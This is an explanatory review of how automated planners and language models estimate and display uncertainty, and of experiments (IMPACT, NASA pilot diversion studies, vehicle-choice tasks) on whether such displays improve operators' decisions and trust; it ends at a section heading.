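Assuming independence makes a chain of steps with a shared cause of failure look riskier than it is. The mistake is more dangerous for backups, because it makes the plan look safer than it is. Suppose an aircraft has two possible landing sites, each with an 80% chance of being open. The chance of having nowhere to land is 4% if the sites close independently, but 20% if the same storm closes both.

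### Simulating many futures

Simulation can handle such links. In each run, the software draws one possible future, for example a morning with no storm, soft sand and a true charge of 13 units. It simulates the plan in that future and records whether the plan worked. The software draws the storm once per run and applies it to both drives, so they fail together as they would in a real storm. If the plan works in 700 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of success is 70%.

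The estimate has a margin of error, because another 1,000 runs would give a slightly different count. With n runs and an estimated probability p, the usual 95% margin is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

When a planner estimates a probability of 0.7 from simulated runs, the 95% margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.9 points with 10,000. Rare disasters take many more runs to estimate than everyday problems. If a plan fails in one of every 1,000 futures, 100 runs will usually contain no failures. More runs reduce sampling error but not errors in the model.

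Simulation also shows how good or bad the outcomes are. Israelsen and colleagues point out that planners often choose plans by their average score, which hides this. A plan that always scores 10 has the same average as one that scores 20 nine times in ten and −80 the tenth time. They therefore compare gains and losses around a threshold that the user chooses:

ratio = average amount above the threshold ÷ average shortfall below it

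Both averages are over all runs. Suppose the threshold is 0, and a robot scores 70 in 80% of runs and −120 in the other 20%. The ratio is (0.8 × 70) ÷ (0.2 × 120), or about 2.3. If each failure scored −240 instead, the success probability would still be 80%, but the ratio would halve.

A planner's inputs may be estimates from another program. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a chain in a system for staff who supervise the refuelling of hydrogen-powered ships. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and a second uses that rate to forecast the hydrogen concentration in the space over the next few moments. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points when the second model was given the true leak rate, and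 by 2.5 when it was given the estimate.

The second model produces a range for each forecast but treats the estimated leak rate as exact, so the range omits uncertainty about the rate. A simulation could include that uncertainty by drawing a different leak rate for each run.

### Confidence from a language model

A language model that writes a plan has no list of failure probabilities to multiply. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes the three main ways to get a confidence figure from such a model.

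The first uses the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Villavicencio and colleagues turned these into an uncertainty score for each word by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of its pieces:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

For a word in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.29. The score measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the plan will work. A model might split its probability between "drive at 09:00" and "leave at nine", which mean the same thing, yet assign a high probability to an impossible battery reading.

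In the second method, users ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. This is easy, but Villavicencio and colleagues warn that such estimates are often too high even when the answer is wrong.

The third is repeated sampling. A developer might ask for the rover's plan 20 times and find that in 14 of the plans the rover drills before taking photographs. The software has to compare the plans' actions, because different wordings can describe the same actions. The 70% agreement measures how consistently the model chooses that order, not the plan's chance of success, since all 20 plans may rest on the same wrong assumption about the battery.

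A language model's plan can be run through a simulator like any other plan. The resulting probability depends on the simulator's model of the world, not on how confident the language model's output sounds.

### Checking the estimates against results

The usual measure of how far a planner's probabilities are from being calibrated, or matching how often its plans succeed, is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort past plans into groups with similar stated probabilities, and compare the average stated probability in each group with the share of plans that succeeded:

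ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share that succeeded in group b − average stated probability in group b|

Here n_b is the number of plans in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a planner has made 100 plans.

| Stated chance | Plans | Succeeded | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7 percentage points. This average hides the most serious error, which is in the top row. An operator who sees 95% expects one plan in 20 to fail, but three in 20 did.

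A low ECE does not make the probabilities useful either. In the table, 74 of the 100 plans succeeded. A planner that gave every plan a 74% chance of success would have an ECE of zero but would not help the operator tell good plans from bad ones.

Calibration also takes a lot of evidence. If a planner's plans succeed 90% of the time, there is a 39% chance that a set of 20 will contain no more than one failure, so its record could easily look like that of a planner whose plans succeed 95% of the time. The record may be biased too, because nobody learns what would have happened to the plans that operators rejected, and those may have been the ones with the most inflated estimates.

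The corresponding test for a range measures how often the true value falls inside it. Flehmig and colleagues tested the ranges from their second model on experiments that were not in its training data.

| Range should contain | Range did contain | Average width, in percentage points of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of readings | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

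They describe the estimates as well calibrated and the ranges as conservative. "Conservative" is the fairer description, because ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it almost nine times in ten. An operator who took them literally would think the forecast much less certain than it was. The ranges are also wide for the decision at hand. Hydrogen becomes flammable at 4% of the air, and the average 95% range spans more than 12 percentage points, so many ranges will include both harmless and flammable concentrations.

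### What each format conveys and hides

| Format | For the rover | Conveys | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 70% chance of keeping the reserve | A value that the operator can compare across plans | How rough the estimate is |
| Frequency | Keeps the reserve in 7 of 10 simulated mornings | What the chance refers to | How realistic the simulated mornings are |
| Words | "Likely to keep the reserve" | A quick overall judgement | The actual value |
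| Bar or range | Finishes with 1 to 3 units | How good or bad the result could be | Which results in the range are likelier |
| Marks on a map | Faint shading over soft sand | Where the risk is | The risk to the whole plan |
| Warning above a threshold | An amber light if the risk exceeds 20% | That the plan needs attention | Whether the risk is 21% or 90% |

*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, explains why percentages are hard to read near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. A rise from 95% to 99% looks smaller but changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. People tend to give too little weight to changes near the ends of the scale. For high-stakes plans, it may be clearer to show the chance of failure, which falls from 5% to 1% in the second case.

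Evidence is mixed on whether people reason better with frequencies or probabilities. Atoyan and colleagues cite studies in which people reasoned better with "1 out of 10" than with "0.1", but also an aircraft identification study in which probabilities worked better, especially for people with experience of the task. Frequencies do have the advantage of prompting people to ask what was counted, which matters because seven successes in ten simulations are different evidence from seven in ten real drives.

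US Navy officers assessing threats told researchers that numbers gave a false sense of accuracy, and they preferred bars. Words are less precise than numbers, and one operator may read "likely" as 60% while another reads it as 85%. Still, Cha and colleagues report that people given numerical probabilities decided no better than people given verbal descriptions, and sometimes decided worse. They cite research suggesting that people sort uncertainty into a few categories anyway. When a language model hedges, the exact wording can also affect how many of its errors people accept.

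Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested a confidence estimate expressed in words in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. The 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid. They could let the robot follow its computed route, drive it by hand or abort the mission. Falling into a crater ended the mission, and debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself. On some missions, the screen showed a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". To choose the label, the software simulated the route 100 times, compared the gains and losses, and picked one of five levels from "very bad" to "very good". The printed formula for converting the simulation results into a label cannot produce all five levels, so the software presumably used a different one.

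Missions failed significantly less often with a computed statement than with none (p < 0.0001), perhaps partly because people aborted more missions, which lost them 3 points rather than the 5 for a failure. The test treated repeated missions by the same person as independent. Conlon and colleagues left out participants who saw randomly chosen labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the statement's accuracy mattered or whether any comment about confidence would have made people more careful.

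### Ranges, maps and warning lights

A range is most useful when it shows something the operator needs for the next decision. Cha and colleagues describe a display for a small robot that accompanies soldiers. One solid square and one faint square beside a battery symbol mean that the robot will certainly lose one level of charge and may lose a second. Another display, for a swarm of drones, marks part of a drone's route in yellow if the drone has enough charge to reach the waypoint but not to return, and in red if it cannot reach the waypoint. The rover's operator could read either display faster than a table of battery probabilities.

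On maps, designers often show uncertainty by blurring an icon or making it fainter. In one experiment that Cha and colleagues describe, people decided whether icons were hostile or friendly, and those who saw only blurred icons did better than those who also saw the probabilities. That task was a choice between two labels, whereas an operator comparing a planner's routes may need the probabilities. For displays in general, the same report recommends distinct steps of colour over gradual changes, because people are poor at judging an absolute shade. It also recommends using each colour for the same thing on every screen and placing related information close together.

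Whoever designs a warning light decides in advance what counts as risky, and the operator can't see that decision. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared lights with numbers. They asked 104 people to choose the right reply to each of ten customer emails. An AI system ranked eight possible replies to each email, and participants knew that its first choice was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw a traffic light beside each reply, and the other half saw a decimal number.

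The results depended on where the thresholds fell. For one email, the AI's first choice scored 0.50 and its second 0.24, so the lights were yellow and red. Of the people shown lights, 43 of 51 answered correctly, compared with 51 of 53 shown numbers. For another email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, so both lights were yellow. This time 45 of 51 people shown lights answered correctly, compared with 35 of 53 shown numbers. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light wrongly put people off the second reply to the first email, while the two yellow lights on the other email led them to judge for themselves.

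This explanation is plausible but rests on two emails, and results for a third email favoured numbers for no clear reason. Everyone saw the emails in the same order, so the difficulty of each one may also have mattered. Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays. I think these cases suggest that a planner's display should give two plans different colours only if the difference between them is large enough to matter.

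### One number for the plan or one per step

A single probability for the whole plan lets an operator compare plans, but it does not show which step to change. Showing a probability for each step identifies the weak one but can make the plan look safer than it is. Ten steps marked "95%" all look fine, although the whole plan may have only a 60% chance of success.

In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues reported an experiment on ways to show uncertainty in a language model's answers to medical questions. They divided 192 people without medical jobs into four groups of 48. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from the same prewritten answers, half of which were wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with separate scores for the main claim and each argument for or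 against it, and the fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

| Result | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
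| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading the words significantly increased agreement with the model, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Discrimination, the gap between those two rates, was 31 percentage points with or without the shading and about 22 points with one score for the whole answer, but the differences were not significant. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

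People who saw scores for separate arguments searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without uncertainty, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have treated the diagram as a check in itself and felt less need for an outside one. The size of the drop in link use is unclear because the paper gives 31.8% for this group overall, but 11.8% when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and those two figures cannot average to 31.8%.

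The experiment does not isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and where their scores came from. The word scores used the model's text probabilities, while the other two used its stated confidence. The researchers accept this because each level of detail calls for its own method in practice, but a red heat map might have the same effect whatever it measured. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is also old and small, and the researchers did not select its answers for good calibration.

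A planner's operator may benefit more from detail than these participants did, because the operator can change an uncertain step. If the rover's drive back has a low probability of success, the operator can have it leave earlier or take another route, whereas someone who finds a doubtful word in a medical answer can only look it up. The safest design would probably always show the plan's overall probability of success, with the probability of each step beneath it, so that operators don't have to multiply them.

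### Naming the cause

If a rover plan shows only a "30% chance of finishing below the reserve", the operator can do little except accept the risk or reject the plan. If it adds "because of soft sand", the operator can look at this morning's images, choose a rockier route, or dismiss the risk because the rover crossed the same ground yesterday. The operator can also see that two drives may fail together if both carry the note "soft sand".

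Cha and colleagues report that in research on planning for unmanned vehicles, marking an outcome as uncertain was useful even without a number, especially if the display could give the reason. In that display, a circle shows how well a plan does on a measure such as time or fuel, and the circle is hollow if the planner's estimate is uncertain. Yellow text gives the reason, such as missing information about a road's condition, and is at the same height as the circle so the operator doesn't have to search the screen for it.

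*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people want to know before giving a robot an unfamiliar household task. The study used real results from robot arms doing 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator. It covered four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task and a failure from that task. The rates appeared as both a frequency and a percentage, for example "1/5 times, or 20% of the time".

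The 101 participants in the analysis each saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, including none. Each kind made them significantly more likely to feel that they had enough information to judge the robot. Success rates had larger effects than descriptions of failures, but participants valued the descriptions highly. They also wanted both the robot's estimates and its past results. Failure descriptions let people prepare, for example by standing ready to catch a vase that the robot may drop.

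People can feel well informed and still judge poorly. The study's estimates were also unusually good, because the researchers had no program that could predict the robot's success and instead presented real test results as predictions. A real system might predict the wrong failure, and a person waiting to catch the vase might then miss the robot knocking over a lamp.

### Training operators to use the estimates

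Flehmig and colleagues argue that an uncertainty display helps only if operators interpret it correctly. They say operators should ideally help develop the system from the start, so that they gain an intuitive sense of how it works. Where that is impractical, operators need training in reading the estimates, or the software needs an extra layer that flags highly uncertain forecasts as potentially unreliable. Atoyan and colleagues add that the display should show uncertainty continuously, not only when a decision is due, and that operators should always be able to inspect the original data.

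When a forecast is highly uncertain, Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to take a preventive measure, such as slowing the refuelling or turning on ventilation, instead of waiting. If the operator does nothing and the gas reaches the flammable limit, a separate emergency system automatically shuts down the refuelling. The researchers have not yet tested the display or this advice with operators.

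The advice suits their system because it has a cautious option with few drawbacks, which many planning problems lack. A rover that waits for better information may miss the satellite, and an aircraft that keeps circling uses up fuel. Even with hydrogen, if the ranges are too wide, operators who repeatedly slow the refuelling for harmless leaks may start to ignore the forecasts, as happens elsewhere with false alarms. Training should therefore cover the system's record as well as the meaning of its ranges, so that operators know, for example, that its 50% range has contained the true value 88% of the time.

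## Whether showing uncertainty leads to better choices between plans

An accurate probability is of little use if operators would choose the same plans without it. Researchers on IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project, tested whether displays that include uncertainty improve their choices. IMPACT developed a planner for teams of unmanned vehicles. The operator picks a "play", such as scouting a route with certain aircraft and ground vehicles, and the planner works out the details. The experiments used a simulated planner, which let the researchers decide when its advice would be wrong.

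### Plan A or plan B

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment. Participants commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. Plan A was better in five out of eight missions. In the other three, plan B was better because the planner lacked information the participant had, such as a change in the commander's intentions. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays.

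*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes what participants saw. The simplest display showed only the two plans. The next added the planner's reasons, as text and as a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The fullest display also made the uncertain wedges and vehicle icons see-through, and added statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

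Someone who always accepted plan A would be right in 62.5% of missions. An overall score can therefore be fairly high even if people catch few mistakes, so the table separates correct acceptances (choosing A when A is better) from correct rejections (choosing B when B is better). The first two columns of figures come from Bhaskara's review, and the last is their average, weighted five to three.

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | All correct choices |
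|---|---|---|---|
| Any display, if the person always accepts plan A | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

With the plans alone, participants did only about 6 percentage points better than someone who accepts every recommendation. Adding reasons improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding uncertainty as well significantly raised correct rejections, from 67% to 81% (an average of 2.0 to 2.4 of the three wrong recommendations), but made no significant difference to correct acceptances.

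Showing uncertainty may have helped participants see where to apply what they knew. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. A note that the effect of fog was uncertain could have prompted them to reconsider a message about the weather. The choice was easier than a real one, because plan B was always right when plan A was wrong.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from showing uncertainty. The only addition to the fullest display that Bhaskara mentions is signs of uncertainty, which would make this a fairly clean test of their effect. However, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview that covers the IMPACT experiments, describes the addition as predictions that included uncertainty. If participants also received new predictions, those could have produced some or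 all of the gain.

### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Stowers, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with college students to separate the two. The task was much the same, but the simplest display already included reasons, the second added predictions, and the third added the uncertainty of those predictions. Bhaskara gives examples from a mission that used an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther to find a man.

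| Display | Example of what it added |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| Reasons and predictions | Hawk should arrive first |
| Reasons, predictions and uncertainty | The length of the search is uncertain, and the planner assumes it will be short |

The uncertainty statement showed participants what information the planner lacked and what assumption it used instead. A participant who had reason to expect a long search could see why the recommendation might be wrong.

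With the fullest display, participants accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones significantly more often than with reasons alone. Workload did not change significantly.

Performance was highest with uncertainty, but the researchers report no significant difference between predictions with uncertainty and predictions without it. That comparison is the one that matters here, because the advantage of the fullest display over reasons has two parts:

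total gain = gain from adding predictions + gain from then adding uncertainty

The experiment supports only the combined benefit of adding predictions and uncertainty, so it does not show that either helped on its own. Suppose participants chose correctly 70% of the time with reasons, 80% with predictions added and 82% with uncertainty added as well (these figures are invented). The fullest display would beat reasons alone by 12 points, but ten of those points would come from the predictions and only two from the uncertainty.

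Showing uncertainty could still have a small benefit that this experiment missed. Only three in every eight recommendations were wrong, so participants had few chances to show that uncertainty helped them catch errors. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, recommend showing sources of uncertainty because performance was best with the fullest display, but the comparisons between displays don't fully support this recommendation.

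A later article makes the experiment harder to interpret because it describes the displays differently. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) lists the three displays as basic information, basic information with reasons, and basic information with reasons and uncertainty, with no separate step for predictions. If that list were accurate, comparing the last two displays would directly test the effect of showing uncertainty, though the last display might also have added predictions. The other accounts of the experiment, including the 2018 overview, agree that the simplest display already gave reasons.

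The two experiments also do not establish how best to display a planner's uncertainty. Both showed it in pictures and text together, and the researchers did not compare how usable the two formats were. In their 2017 paper, Stowers and colleagues suggest that operators might respond very differently to a percentage than to a more ambiguous picture.

### Slower choices, or faster ones

The IMPACT experiments had different results for response time. Mercado and colleagues found no increase as they added information, and presented this as an advance on earlier work in which better decisions had taken more time and effort. In the second experiment, response time increased, which Stowers and colleagues attributed to the extra reading.

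The layout may explain part of the difference. In the first experiment, participants got the information from text, a pie chart and the vehicle icons on the map. The second experiment put most of it in a separate area below the map, where participants had to read text and sliding scales. Its fullest display also held one more layer of information than any display in the first. Operators with minutes to spare can accept a slower choice if it is more accurate, but those responding to an attack may not have time for one.

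The two experiments also differ on usability. Participants in the first rated the display with reasons and the display with uncertainty equally usable, and both more usable than the plans alone. Participants in the second rated the display with predictions highest and the one that added uncertainty lowest. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of the second interface, reports that usability appeared to fall with uncertainty even as performance rose. A designer who relied on users' ratings might therefore remove uncertainty from a display on which people had made their best choices.

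### Other displays from the same research group

Bhaskara's review covers three more sets of experiments, by overlapping groups of researchers, whose results are less favourable to adding information. In one, participants watched a simulated robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers. During pauses in the simulation, they answered questions about the robot's reasons and what would happen next. They answered better when the display included predictions, but adding uncertainty did not improve their answers further. Participants did not choose between plans, so the result only shows how well they understood the robot.

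In another set of studies, participants guided a convoy while a planner called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason for it, such as dense fog, and some saw both the reason and how old the report of fog was. People who saw just the suggestion and the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw no reason, but those who also saw the report's age accepted about as many.

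The age of a report indicates how uncertain it is, since fog may clear in an hour. But participants had to judge for themselves how much an hour mattered, and the researchers think this ambiguity confused them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with information about both routes on the screen, giving reasons no longer helped overall, and it seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

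In a third set of two experiments, participants chose routes for a group of soldiers. In the second experiment, the soldiers had a robot with them, and the group used less fuel when participants saw the reasons behind each suggested route than when they saw the basic display. When participants also saw predictions of the resources needed for the whole mission, fuel use fell between the two. Battery use did not show the same differences. Bhaskara concludes that reasons often help, but that the fullest display is not always the best.

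### A direct test of confidence labels

The clearest later test of showing uncertainty varied it separately from everything else. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. For every mission, participants chose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and visibility to others. The three measures had different weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

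For 67 of the students, the screen also showed whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often the program was right. Everyone did half the missions with a simple display and half with a detailed one that showed how the program had calculated its scores.

Overall, people who saw the labels were no better or worse at accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice, and they did not differ in speed, workload, trust or usability ratings. The labels also did not make the detailed display more useful, although the researchers had expected low-confidence labels to prompt people to study the details.

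When the program was labelled only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its advice, both bad and good, than when it was labelled highly confident. They also took longer and found the work harder, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out because each appeared about equally often.

Simple arithmetic shows why the labels alone could not help. With equal numbers of each label, someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 75% of the time:

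(90% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 75%

Someone who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would be right only 65% of the time, because those recommendations were still right more often than not:

(90% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 65%

The labels could therefore improve choices only by prompting people to check the doubtful recommendations more effectively. The researchers assigned the labels at random within the correct recommendations and within the incorrect ones, so a low-confidence label did not indicate which problem to check for, such as rain on the route.

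These bare confidence labels differ from the IMPACT displays, where the uncertainty statements named a cause. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also distinguish uncertainty about something in the environment from confidence in the final advice. A participant who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain still has to decide whether it affects the choice, but knows which factor to consider. The null result is strong evidence against bare confidence labels in this task, but weaker evidence against displays that identify the source of the uncertainty.

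Confidence labels may also work better in other settings. In an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so disagreeing with it was a good strategy. Some studies of graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have found benefits when people had another task at the same time. The students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. A busy operator might gain more from a label that shows which proposals most need attention.

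### Detail that makes people agree more often

Most later experiments have varied reasons and predictions without measuring uncertainty separately. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite that review and two others as evidence that transparency can improve how people use advice without adding time or effort. This is encouraging for fuller displays, but "transparency" in this literature covers reasons, predictions and uncertainty, so a favourable average does not show that displaying uncertainty helps.

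Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) at the University of Western Australia tested 193 people on the vehicle task described above to look more closely at where the improvement comes from, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. One display gave the program's final scores for each vehicle. The other also showed which conditions the program had taken into account and how much each had changed the scores. The program was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

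| Average result | Final scores only | Scores and how they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision, in seconds | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

A response counted as a correct acceptance only if the participant chose the right vehicle and correctly said whether the program's information was accurate. The extra detail helped most with the less reliable program, whose good advice people otherwise tended to reject. Gegoff and colleagues think decisions became faster because their display used icons and graphs, whereas other displays had relied on text.

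The share of bad recommendations that people rejected did not change significantly. This is surprising, because the detailed display exposed the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so people could find the error by comparing the two. With the detailed display, people rejected 76% of bad recommendations from the less reliable program but only 65% from the more reliable one. They may have stopped comparing the map and the graph once they trusted the program, although the researchers did not record where they looked.

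Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found the same pattern for detail in 2024. More detail increased correct acceptances and made decisions faster, but it did not increase correct rejections, and people became more inclined to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong. Mercado's participants, by contrast, improved mainly at rejecting bad plans when they saw uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may therefore help people reject bad plans when further explanation does not. The comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks and displays differed in many other ways.

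Two experiments in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) are more discouraging. Participants could check the program's advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. More transparency made them check less often but did not make their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved effort without lowering accuracy, but in operation it would be a benefit only if the advice people stopped checking was sound.

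Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in the other 2021 experiment, which Bhaskara led, participants with greater transparency rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from good advice.

### Letting people choose the detail

People who skim a detailed display because it is always there might read it more carefully if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Participants used a simple display, a detailed one, and one that let them request the detail for each mission. The program was right 80% of the time.

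Participants asked for the detail on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took only a click. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they had rated difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. About one in six participants in the first experiment and about one in four in the second never asked for it.

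Letting operators choose whether to see the detail did not improve their decisions compared with always showing it. More unexpectedly, the detailed display did not significantly improve their overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment. It again increased correct acceptances, but not correct rejections. The researchers suspect that switching between simple and detailed displays from one mission to the next made the detail harder to use in the first experiment. In the second, they gave each display its own block of missions, and the result moved closer to their earlier findings but did not reach significance (p = 0.07 across the three displays).

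Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. On average, the detailed display helped people tell good advice from bad, decide faster and find the work easier. The improvement came from accepting more good advice. People did not correctly reject bad advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the program. Including the null results makes the estimate more trustworthy, but all six experiments used much the same task, mostly with students.

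### Information without a recommendation

A recommendation may discourage people from studying the information beside it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students doing the same vehicle task. Each student did one block of missions with recommendations and one without. A third of the students had no additional information, a third saw the program's final scores, and a third saw both the scores and how the program had calculated them.

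People were better at spotting inaccurate information when they had no recommendation, which suggests that they examined the information more closely. But they also chose vehicles more slowly and less accurately. Additional information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

So withholding the planner's preferred plan would not be a simple way to stop people from agreeing with it too often, at least for beginners. Students without a recommendation still had to weigh three measures for each vehicle, and paying closer attention to the program's figures did not make up for the missing advice. Experienced operators might weigh the measures better, but their plans would also involve many more steps than choosing between two vehicles.

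## How probabilities and reasons change trust and checking

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or paid volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. NASA tested similar displays with airline pilots, who have their own views about where to land. The pilots used the planner described earlier, which estimates the risk of each route and runway for a damaged aircraft. NASA has since built the planner into a tool for ground staff who might one day support aircraft flown by a single pilot.

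*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier NASA experiment in which a planner gave pilots a plain list of runways. The planner generally led to quicker and better decisions in very poor weather. But many pilots preferred long runways, even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who made poor choices for this reason tended to have fatal crashes in the simulator. The list had not made the risk of each option clear, and the researchers thought the pilots might have chosen differently if it had.

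### Three displays for choosing an airport

NASA then ran two experiments on diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than its planned destination. Both compared three displays.

| Display | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| Basic | The airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance |
| With probability | The same, plus a sentence such as "There is a 55% chance" of completing the approach and landing |
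| With reasons | All of this, plus the factors behind the percentage, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing |

The percentage is the chance of landing at the first attempt, so 55% means a 45% chance of having to break off the approach and try again. This is easy to misread as a 45% chance of crashing. The sentence on the screen does not explain the difference, so pilots in the 2014 experiment learned it in training.

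Pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts with every display, so the experiments tested the effect of showing the planner's evaluation, not of giving pilots more facts about the airports.

### When pilots had facts the planner lacked

In the 2014 experiment, 12 airline pilots worked through six scenarios on PowerPoint slides, two with each display. In each scenario, a flight near Denver had to divert. The pilot rated the safety of five possible runways and then ranked them from best to worst, with no time limit. The slides listed the runways in random order, so pilots with the basic display could not tell which one the planner preferred.

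In half the scenarios, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other half, only the pilot knew why the flight had to land, for example because a passenger was ill or a windshield had shattered. Pilots could also see which airports had good medical and maintenance facilities, but the planner did not take this into account. The runway the planner rated safest was therefore not the best choice in these scenarios.

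The table shows the average correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Scenarios | Basic | With probability | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot had facts that the planner lacked | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When pilots had extra facts, seeing the probability did not bring their rankings closer to the planner's, which suggests that they did not follow the number blindly. Adding reasons did bring their rankings closer, even though the planner's advice was unsuitable. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. They also point out that the scenarios differed, which could explain the closer agreement. None of the changes across displays in the table was statistically significant,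 and each figure is based on only about 12 rankings.

Another comparison gave a similar result. The researchers combined all the pilots' rankings into one typical ranking per scenario. When pilots had extra facts, their average correlation with this ranking was 0.72 with the basic display, 0.65 with the probability and 0.48 with the reasons. Pilots who could read the reasons agreed more with the planner and less with the typical ranking. This difference was also not significant, and a typical ranking is only a rough substitute for a correct answer.

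Pilots' ratings of seven statements about relying on the planner indicated significantly more trust with the reasons than with the basic display. Trust with the probability alone fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. All 12 pilots preferred the display with reasons, and one said that it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Their rankings also came closest to the unsuitable advice with that display.

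### Six aircraft to land at once

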